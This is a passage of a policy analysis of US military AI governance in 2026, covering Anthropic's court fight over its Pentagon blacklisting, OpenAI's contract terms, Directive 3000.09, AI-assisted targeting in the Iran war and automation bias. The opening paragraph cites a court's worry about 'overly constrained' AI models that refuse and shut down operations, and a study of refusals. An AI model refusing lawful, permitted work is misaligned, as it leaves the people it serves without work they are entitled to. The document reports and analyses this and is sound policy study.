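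The D.C. Circuit was more convincing about the Pentagon's basic worry. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of "overly constrained AI models" that shut down and cause operations to fail. A military has to plan for that, but the refusal study suggests that the worry applies at least as much to some of Anthropic's competitors.

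In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Many more briefs supported Anthropic, including one from employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. Another came from Alan Rozenshtein, who thinks Congress, not companies, should set the rules for military AI. That view is consistent with his support for Anthropic, because letting the Pentagon choose its suppliers does not require letting it punish the ones it rejects. Lin agreed that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from Anthropic.

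### Where the case stands in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and no decision on the request appears to have been published by early December. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch. Those cases are some evidence, but three is a small sample.

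For now, the designation under the 2018 law keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's information systems, including those that contractors supply. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's ban for the rest of the government and Hegseth's order against all business with Anthropic. So a defense contractor can use Claude for civilian customers but can't build it into a system for the Pentagon.

The Pentagon's position has not been entirely consistent. In April 2026, the press reported that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model Mythos. Lin wrote that the government had not explained why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

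### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It named three "red lines": its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons systems, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit". The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits. But the contract excerpt in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* is weaker than the red lines.

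OpenAI's contract lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Since no statute bans such weapons, this limit depends mostly on the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09. The contract also bars the system from making high-stakes decisions, but only those that already require a person's approval. Both clauses mainly restate existing rules, but they have some value because they give OpenAI a contractual complaint if the Pentagon breaks those rules.

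The contracts would add more if they held the Pentagon to the rules of early 2026 instead of following its policy as it changes. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) examines this question, which became more important once Trump ordered an update of the directive.

The first version also drew criticism over surveillance. Astral Codex Ten found nothing in it to stop the Pentagon from analyzing data on Americans in ways the law already permits. On 2 March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additions that he said would prevent domestic spying. He also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract. That restriction would go beyond existing law, which allows the NSA to use AI. But The Intercept (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had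 not released the contract, so outsiders could not check what the Pentagon had affirmed.

Two of the cases from the discussion of lawful use show how the terms differ, together with two uses that neither company's limits prohibit:

| Use | Existing law | Anthropic's limits | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone selects and attacks missile launchers without an operator | Lawful in some settings | Prohibited | The contract prohibits it only where existing rules require human control; the red line prohibits it |
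| The NSA analyzes bought data on five million people in the United States | Probably lawful for a proper intelligence purpose | Prohibited | Requires a change to the contract, according to Altman |
| A model ranks targets and an officer approves each one | Lawful with feasible precautions | Apparently allowed | Allowed |
| The military breaks into an enemy's computer network | Lawful in many cases | Allowed | Allowed |

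Anthropic's two limits clearly go beyond the law, but "mass surveillance" and "lethal autonomous warfare" have no settled legal meanings, so the two sides could disagree about a borderline case. OpenAI's wording borrows the government's own rules, which avoids much of that problem but gives up most of the extra protection.

OpenAI's stronger protection is technical. It provides its models only through the cloud, leaves their safety training in place, and runs filters that it can update. It does not install the models on "edge devices", such as the computer inside a drone, where someone could use them for autonomous weapons. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI criticized competitors that "relied primarily on usage policies". That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon, under which Anthropic could neither see nor stop a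 violation. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safety layer in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

The filters could restrict military use more than the contract wording does, but only if they work and OpenAI is willing to use them. Suppose an officer asks for help with an autonomous weapon that is lawful and that Pentagon policy permits. OpenAI's red line forbids this, although the contract allows it. If the filter blocks the request, the Pentagon can complain that it can't use the model for "all lawful purposes". If OpenAI adjusts the filter to match the contract, it stops enforcing the red line without any public change in wording.

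The arrangement also fits poorly with the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. OpenAI says it runs software that checks the military's use of its models, whereas Anthropic had no access to Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. If the Pentagon fears that a supplier will interrupt an operation, OpenAI is better able to do so. The Pentagon could answer that it trusts a company that accepted its terms more than one that rejected them, but NSPM-11 doesn't allow even a trusted supplier to have the ability to disable a system that missions depend on. If missions come to depend on OpenAI's models, the company may have to change its filters or give the government control of them.

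Google and xAI probably accepted similar language, since the Pentagon made "all lawful uses" a condition for putting Claude on GenAI.mil and both companies now supply models there.

### The standard clause

The Pentagon's standard "any lawful use" language was due by 8 July 2026. As of early December, no such text appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the department met the deadline. Officials obtained such terms in the OpenAI agreement without a standard clause.

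The clause's effects would depend on its exact wording. A clause that only granted permission would override a developer's usage policy but leave the developer free to train its models to refuse. If the clause also required suppliers to remove refusals, they would probably need separate military versions of their models. It could also cover subcontractors, as the language the Pentagon offered Anthropic did. A small company that builds planning software on someone else's model would then have to promise rights it might lack if the model's developer had not agreed to the same clause.

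"Any lawful use" removes limits that go beyond the law. It does not add a limit of its own, because an unlawful use would be illegal even without a contract.

### Ending contracts under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 generally requires agencies to drop any supplier that has "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policy. Agencies must report exceptions to the White House, which makes termination the default, although Klare describes the provision as a power to end contracts.

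The words "repeatedly" and "pattern" should protect a company that makes one mistake or objects once. But "conduct" covers more than breach of contract, so a developer might violate the policy by changing a military model several times without approval, or by repeatedly blocking lawful missions with its filters. The policy also forbids ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, so a supplier that kept helping an agency spy illegally on Americans should lose its contract too. This use of the order is unlikely, because the agency would have to report the supplier that was helping it.

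Agencies could already end contracts when their needs changed, so the order mainly makes it harder for officials to keep a supplier that the White House dislikes. Losing a contract is a milder penalty than a supply chain risk designation, because the company can still sell to other customers, including defense contractors. The order also does little to a company like Anthropic that refuses the terms before signing, since there is no new contract to end. If an agency used the order against a supplier for criticizing the government in public, the company could make the free speech argument that Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington.

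## Human judgment over the use of force

OpenAI's contract prohibits autonomous weapons only where existing rules require human control, so the strength of this ban depends on those rules. The main one is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense under Biden, approved the current version on 25 January 2023.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

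The central rule in the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select its own. The directive does not define "appropriate" or specify when a person must exercise judgment or for how long.

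Other requirements give the rule some substance. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or stop or prompt the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand its screen, see its status and switch its functions on and off. Testers must try it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. These testing rules apply to every procurement route, so the Army can't lawfully avoid them by choosing a fast track. However, the Pentagon's testing office has shrunk and may not check for compliance.

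The directive aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission. It states that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, and it gives no number for what is acceptable.

Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check the design, the risk to people and things that are not targets, the test results and the legal review. When the military need is urgent, any of these four officials can ask the deputy secretary to waive the process.

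Whether a weapon needs this review depends on who selects the target and what the weapon is for:

| System | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile homes in on one launcher that an analyst picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone attacks a particular group of four launchers that an operator picked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A drone searches 100 square kilometers and attacks any launcher it finds | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
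| A ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles while an operator watches and can stop it | Autonomous, with supervision | No, because it defends a crewed ship |
| A system picks out enemy radios and jams them | Autonomous | No, because the force is non-lethal and aimed at equipment |

The searching drone needs review because an operator who sends it after launchers in general has not selected a target. A general class of targets, or even one model of tank, does not count as a "specific target group". The exemption for defensive guns covers only attacks on equipment, so a gun that automatically fired at soldiers approaching a base would also need review.

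The line between attacking a chosen group and searching for targets is less clear in battle. Tan imagines a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If they drove at 30 kilometers an hour, they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometers, possibly among other tanks that no operator selected. The directive doesn't establish whether a swarm that searches for them still counts as semi-autonomous.

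A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets come to differ substantially from what the officials approved, so a software update can require one. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that safety features work. An armed drone that received a new model every month would need monthly testing and perhaps several more reviews. But the directive also encourages quick repairs by requiring testers to show, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

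The directive also quotes all five of the 2020 principles and requires AI in weapons to conform to them. In January 2026, Hegseth told the CDAO to align AI policy guidance with his memorandum, but the CDAO has no authority to rewrite the directive, which belongs to the under secretary for policy. Eleven months after Hegseth declared an end to equitable AI, a team that puts the launcher detector on an armed drone must therefore still take "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias".

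### Two common misreadings

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, although many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He added that it does not cover early scientific and technical research, so a laboratory can experiment with an autonomous weapon before any senior official reviews it.

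Others believe that Pentagon policy requires a person to approve each strike. Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against drones, said in 2021 that the policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". He was "simply wrong", according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. A Pentagon official made the same mistake after the directive was revised, citing it in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* as proof that operators of autonomous systems have "always been in the loop".

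The directive does not contain the word "loop". A commander who launches the searching drone has judged that launchers are worth attacking, that the area is suitable and that two hours is a reasonable time to search. Three senior officials could decide that this is an appropriate level of judgment, even though nobody approves the individual shots.

The official may have been describing practice. Tan knew of no report that the United States had fielded an offensive weapon that selects its own targets. Some American drones, such as the Altius from the defense company Anduril, seem capable of it, but operators reportedly still make the final decision to attack. The Pentagon hasn't said directly that it uses no such weapons. In 2023, its officials repeatedly declined to discuss which systems had gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on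 lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

There are also signs that the practice could change. The journalist Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Project Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment about a secret program to turn jet skis into autonomous weapons. In 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to involve a person in each decision an autonomous system makes (The Washington Times, 2024). The Pentagon would not have to change the directive before using such weapons.

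### How much judgment is appropriate?

American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and its surroundings. This is a good reason not to require approval for every shot. If a missile will hit a ship in 20 seconds, waiting for an officer to approve each burst of defensive fire may get the crew killed. An officer has no comparable reason to let a drone choose which vehicles to attack in a crowded town.

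Military leaders also worry that rivals will field faster weapons. Ross Coffman, a retired lieutenant general, told the website Task & Purpose that adversaries are developing weapons that detect movement and fire automatically. If such a weapon reacts faster than a person can, an army that insists on human approval may lose. But this argument is strongest for defense, where the directive already waives senior review, and much weaker for attacks that commanders plan hours ahead.

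Critics want a firmer standard. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argued that the Pentagon should adopt "meaningful human control" instead. Tan points out that this phrase is just as ambiguous, though it sounds stricter. A lawyer could argue that launching the drone with a two-hour limit gives the commander meaningful control of it.

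A minimum requirement would limit the military more than a new adjective would. The Pentagon could, for instance, require an operator to approve every attack that is likely to kill people, with an exception for defense against incoming fire. This would still allow the ship's gun but rule out the searching drone, at least where launchers have crews. But the drone would become useless when jamming cut its link to the operator, which is when an autonomous weapon is most valuable.

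The current wording can also cause friction with allies. The Cove, an Australian Army website, identifies three policy wordings among Australia's coalition partners, including the American one. Officers in a shared headquarters could assess the same proposed strike under different national rules, with only seconds to decide whether to authorize it.

### The update due in September 2026

In NSPM-11, Trump gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. As of early December, no update to the 2023 version appears to be public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished the update without publishing it, though it published both earlier versions.

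A delay would not be surprising, because the Pentagon's normal process for a new directive takes about 160 working days and the 90 days contained only about 62. At that pace, an update begun on the day Trump signed NSPM-11 would be finished in late January 2027.

Trump left the direction of the changes fairly open. The White House asked for "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". "Deliberate" suggests care. Respect for the chain of command could mean that software must not make decisions that belong to an officer, or that a supplier must not interfere with those decisions, which was Hegseth's complaint about Anthropic.

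Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked in a letter to Hegseth how the Pentagon would protect troops and allies if the update to the directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. A Senate proposal to write the directive into law would make such changes harder.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more unmanned weapons. In September, Hegseth announced a new headquarters, Autonomous Warfare Command, to unite the military's scattered drone programs. A memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target date for the command to begin operating, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Remotely piloted drones will not need senior review, but a new command under pressure to deliver could submit many more weapons that do need it.

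### Software that proposes targets

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". It therefore probably does not cover a language model that ranks targets for an officer but does not fire weapons, even if the officer accepts every recommendation within seconds.

However, some targeting software might reasonably count as part of a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment and services they need to work, which could include a program that a missile battery needs to find targets. This argument is harder to make for software that serves an entire headquarters and passes targets to aircraft, ships and artillery.

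Even if the directive did cover the ranking model, the model would not need the senior review, because it would fall under the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. The directive's definition of these includes weapons that point out potential targets and prioritize selected ones, as long as an operator decides which to engage. Coverage would mainly bring realistic testing, an understandable screen and certified training for operators. These would help prevent careless approvals, but no senior official would have to decide whether 20 seconds per target is enough.

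Some people want to close the gap. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software-driven "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defense bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change".

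The practical objection is that planning software does much more than produce target lists. A staff might use the same model to schedule fuel trucks, translate a captured document and rank launchers as targets. Testing the scheduling and translation as if they were weapons would waste time. A narrower rule could cover any software output that names or ranks something to attack, whichever program produced it. That rule would also apply to AI agents, which Tan notes do not fit clearly into the existing categories because they can plan and carry out several steps.

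The military could improve the software without waiting for a new rule. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* recommends that the CDAO collect lessons from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop tools together. It also recommends that the CDAO pay for teams at the regional commands to help evaluate decision-support systems where people use them.

### One targeting cycle

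The 2018 edition of the Pentagon's joint targeting doctrine divides targeting into six stages. Suppose a commander wants to stop an enemy from firing missiles at a port:

| Stage | What happens | Main rules on human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The commander decides that the missile launchers must be destroyed | Law of armed conflict and rules of engagement |
| 2. Target development | The detector flags vehicles, a language model ranks them and analysts check the results | Law of armed conflict and targeting doctrine; probably not Directive 3000.09 |
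| 3. Choice of weapon | Software suggests a missile and estimates the damage to nearby houses | The legal duties of precaution and proportionality; probably not Directive 3000.09 |
| 4. Decision | An officer approves an attack on launcher 14 | Law of armed conflict; the officer answers for the decision |
| 5. Execution | A missile homes in on launcher 14, or a drone searches for launchers itself | Directive 3000.09, along with the legal duty to call off an attack that has become unlawful |
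| 6. Assessment | Software compares images from before and after, and analysts judge whether to strike again | Targeting doctrine, and investigation if civilians may have died |

The directive's rule on human judgment clearly applies only in the fifth stage. By then, people and software have already chosen a semi-autonomous missile's target in the second, third and fourth stages, so little is left to decide. NSPM-11 covers AI in all six stages and requires rigorous testing, but it doesn't specify how much human judgment a strike needs. A developer's terms could also apply at any stage that uses its model, unless the developer has agreed to allow any lawful use.

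The second stage includes two checks on the target. In vetting, intelligence analysts check whether the information about it is accurate. In validation, the staff confirm that attacking it would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a warning, printed in bold in the Joint Chiefs' 2016 manual on target development, that a lack of "due diligence" at this stage can have "negative strategic repercussions". A language model could do much of the reading for both checks, but it could also produce a convincing summary of a file that is ten years out of date.

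### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg described the new edition on 25 June after seeing internal documents. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a French-language article based on Bloomberg's report, says the new edition opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets.

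The Pentagon has not released the text, so outsiders know only a few phrases from it. The most important one refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, by the software company SoftwareSeni, quotes this phrase and concludes that commanders will supervise strikes that AI starts and will have only seconds to veto them.

That goes further than the quoted words. The "actions" could be strikes, but they could also be pointing a camera at a suspicious truck or requesting another satellite image. Strikes would be a large change, while the other two would not involve force. It is impossible to tell which is meant without the surrounding paragraphs.

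Even if SoftwareSeni's reading is right, the doctrine would not replace the directive. Doctrine describes how commanders should normally operate, but they can depart from it when circumstances require. If software began strikes and a person could only veto them, the software and weapon together would arguably meet the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system, because they could select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The system would then need senior review unless an exemption applied.

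### Maven in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the largest test so far of AI in American targeting. The main tool was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built from the Pentagon's older Project Maven. It combines intelligence on a digital map, where staff can follow a target from discovery to strike.

According to Manson, more than 179 streams of data flow into Maven. GZERO Media (2026) reported that it could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, including Claude, and 5,000 a day afterward. Three weeks into the war, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent program with stable funding, and by then every regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

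The 5,000 figure measures processing capacity, not strikes. American forces reportedly hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. But at the higher capacity, human checking can quickly become the bottleneck. Checking 1,000 targets a day at 15 minutes each would take about 21 officers on 12-hour shifts, and checking 5,000 would take about 104. If only 21 officers were available for 5,000 targets, they would have about three minutes for each.

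The language models' role is less clear. In Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, an unnamed official describes staff giving a model a list of potential targets and asking it to prioritize them, taking into account factors such as where aircraft are. People then review the answer. The article presents this as current practice in the Iran campaign, but one anonymous official is weak evidence. If the description is accurate, this is the kind of system that probably falls outside Directive 3000.09.

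Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said in March that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot and when. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also says that human judgment stayed central to targeting, but argues that AI changed how that judgment works. The danger in that change, according to Manson's reporting, is that officers have less and less opportunity to verify what the system gives them. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, concluded that the degree of human oversight in Iran "remains unclear".

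### The school in Minab

The strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek reported in November that accounts citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Since the Pentagon has not released its findings, the causes are much less certain than the deaths:

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
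|---|---|
| A strike hit the school and killed more than 100 children | Established |
| American forces used Maven in the campaign | Established |
| Maven included Claude at the time | Reported by journalists |
| The target information was out of date | Reported, citing American officials |
| Maven proposed the school as a target or failed to flag the error | Not known |
| Claude played a part in this strike | Not known |
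| Officers relied too much on AI | Reported, but disputed |

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The company may be right, but it has an interest in the answer, and the Pentagon holds the evidence that could settle the matter. The logs should record who or what nominated the target, which images the reviewers opened and how long they looked at them.

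Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. His uncertainty is plausible, because a court later found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used its model. The company's ban on lethal autonomous warfare covered little, since Claude could apparently still rank targets for an officer to approve.

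Two different failures could lead to the same strike. If an old database listed the building as military, a careful officer who checked every field might still have approved the strike, and investigators would have to ask why nobody updated the database. If the officer saw warning signs on the screen but trusted the software's recommendation over them, the failure would be over-reliance. The first failure is older than AI, but fast software makes it more dangerous by turning more old records into targets before anyone rechecks them.

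AI could also have helped to prevent the strike. A program could compare each proposed target with recent satellite images and public maps, and stop the process if it found a playground. Trump wrote in NSPM-11 that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", and such checks are one way it might. The benefit depends on commanders spending some of the time AI saves on checks rather than all of it on more targets.

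### Evidence on over-reliance

According to Oliverio, witnesses at the September hearing on AI targeting also warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. Psychologists call the underlying problem automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

One of the clearest measurements comes from medicine. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess breast scans with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong:

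| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the best group misread most scans when the advice was wrong. The participants were trained specialists doing their normal work, without the danger of combat.

Holbrook and colleagues simulated drone strikes in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They showed volunteers brief images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then gave a random opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell from about 70 to about 50 percent. But the volunteers were civilians judging ambiguous images in a simulation, and soldiers with real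 intelligence might be harder to sway.

A short AI course for millions of staff could make many inexperienced people more likely to trust AI too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Lauren Kahn and Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with a decision aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and this tendency leveled off among people who knew a lot.

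During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew accepted that classification. Patriot is a defensive system with a human supervisor, so a similar weapon today would be exempt from the directive's senior review.

Suppose software proposes 5,000 targets and 250 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the errors would let 50 through. If they deferred to the software and caught only 45 percent, they would let about 138 through. A second reviewer who worked from separate evidence and also caught 80 percent would reduce the 50 to ten, but one who read the same outdated file as the first might not catch any.

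Nobody outside the Pentagon knows how often officers catch errors in proposed targets, but the Pentagon could measure it. Airport security managers already insert images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. In exercises, commanders could add schools and clinics to the list of proposed targets, vary the time allowed for each decision, and count how many of these false targets officers approve. If officers caught 90 percent of the errors in three minutes but only half in 20 seconds, the Pentagon would have a basis for setting a minimum review time, which no current rule requires.

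## What makes an AI principle binding

A minimum review time for targets would protect people only if commanders had to respect it. A rule's rank, from statute down to toolkit, is a rough guide to whether they would. Four questions give a better one:

- Who must obey the rule?
- Who may waive it?
- Who checks?
- What follows a breach?

A speed limit has clear answers to all four. A parent's advice to drive carefully has few checks and no fines, though it may still slow a teenager down. The main rules on military AI fall somewhere between the two:

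| Rule | Who must obey | Who may waive it | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 principles | Pentagon personnel | The secretary, and probably the Barrier Removal Board | The CDAO, with occasional audits | Nothing specified |
| January 2026 memorandum | Pentagon personnel, some with deadlines | The secretary | Senior officials, who get monthly reports on the showcase projects | AI systems with weak usage and mission figures may lose funding; nothing specified for missed deadlines |
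| NSPM-11 | The Pentagon, intelligence agencies and others with a national security role | The president; agency heads may keep a banned supplier for up to a year | White House staff and the agencies themselves | Suppliers can lose contracts; nothing specified for officials |
| Directive 3000.09 | Everyone in the Pentagon who develops or uses these weapons | The deputy secretary, for senior review in urgent cases | Senior reviewers and testers | A weapon that needs approval should not go ahead without it |
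| Contract clause | The Pentagon and the supplier | Both together | Each side, as far as it can see what the other does | A claim for breach, or the end of the contract |
| Statute | The president and the Pentagon | Congress, or an official named in the act | Congressional committees, auditors and sometimes courts | Congress can cut funds; a court can order compliance if someone is able to sue |

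People can't safely ignore a rule marked "nothing specified", because anyone who defies a secretary's order risks discipline. But the first of the 2020 principles requires "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a superior would struggle to prove that someone had used less.

The January 2026 memorandum enforces speed more strongly than responsible AI. Hegseth gave each of his seven showcase projects a single accountable leader, who must demonstrate progress every month. The CDAO has to rank other AI efforts "by speed and impact", and budget analysts review exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. The paragraph on responsible AI sets two deadlines but requires no reporting, so the speed requirements are more likely to affect an officer's career.

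### The Barrier Removal Board

In the same Department of War memorandum, Hegseth told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles for immediate resolution.

The waiver authority must be narrower than its literal wording, which covers every rule Congress didn't write. A secretary's subordinates cannot waive an order from the president, and nobody in the Pentagon can waive the Constitution or a treaty. Waiving a contract term that protects a supplier requires the supplier's consent. The authority still covers most of what the Pentagon has written about AI, including the 2020 principles, the 2021 tenets and the CDAO's guidance.

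The board might claim the power to waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09, because the directive isn't a statute. But the directive has its own, narrower waiver process, which the deputy secretary controls. Hegseth outranks the deputy and could give the board a broader power, but he did not mention the directive. Since June 2026, the board would also have to explain how a waiver fits with the "rigorous" testing that Trump ordered in NSPM-11.

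There is a good case for such a board. Pentagon rules come from many offices, and officials are more likely to suffer for approving a bad project than for blocking one. A program manager can spend months collecting signatures to satisfy a rule whose author retired years ago. A single body that meets every month can end these delays. An open waiver is also better than a team skipping a step without telling anyone.

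The weakness is how Hegseth set up the board. Michael runs it and oversees the CDAO, which writes the responsible AI guidance. He also has a vote on whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development. Hegseth's unclassified memorandum sets no criteria or time limit for waivers and does not require the board to publish them, so outsiders may never learn which requirements the board has set aside.

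Trump was more careful with exceptions in NSPM-11, which limits any exception for a supplier to one year and requires the agency head to report it personally. The board could adopt similar terms for its own waivers without losing much speed.

### A presidential order that nobody can enforce in court

NSPM-11 ends with a standard disclaimer that it "is not intended to, and does not, create any right or benefit" enforceable in court against the government, its officials or any other person.

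If an intelligence agency skips the required tests and its model wrongly flags a man in Ohio as a foreign agent, he cannot sue the agency for breaking NSPM-11. Neither can an analyst who had to use the model, or a company that lost the contract to a less reliable competitor.

The clause doesn't remove rights that come from other sources. The man in Ohio might have a claim under a privacy statute or the Constitution, if he ever found out. Anthropic's two lawsuits relied on statutes and the Constitution, and it won one of them. A supplier that loses its contract under NSPM-11 can still sue over the contract. Trump let agencies end contracts "for default", meaning the supplier failed to perform, or "for convenience", meaning the government no longer wants the work and normally pays for what the supplier has done. A supplier has much more reason to fight a termination for default.

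The clause is sensible because without it, every presidential instruction to an agency could lead to a lawsuit, and presidents would probably write fewer and vaguer ones. But the clause leaves enforcement to the president's own staff, and a White House that wants agencies to adopt AI quickly is less likely to punish one for skipping tests.

### What GAO found in ten projects

GAO's review of 14 October 2026 is the best public evidence on whether Pentagon staff follow the principles. The auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, and others process surveillance or help with tactical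 decisions, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

| Topic | Result |
|---|---|
| Project requirements | Four respondents said these were not aligned with the 2021 tenets |
| Monitoring after fielding | Seven expected continuous monitoring and three did not know |
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some and four had not |
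| Oversight bodies | Nine of the ten components had set one up in their guidance or started to |
| Oversight activities | Seven of the ten had taken steps to establish these in guidance |

It is reassuring that six teams had found risks, because any AI system in combat has some and these teams had looked for them. The four that had found none are more worrying. No respondent ruled out monitoring, so the three who didn't know whether it was planned may not have been in charge of that stage. Still, someone who builds a military system ought to know whether anyone will check if its accuracy declines.

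Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that has barely started writing its requirements could truthfully answer that they don't yet reflect the tenets.

Other answers pointed to practical obstacles that could prevent even a willing team from following the guidance. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said the responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. An Air Force respondent complained that companies disclosed too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models.

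The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It ended five months before Hegseth redefined responsible AI, so his speech cannot have caused the mismatch between the tenets and four projects' requirements. The survey indicates how well the tenets worked before he challenged them.

### What so small a sample can show

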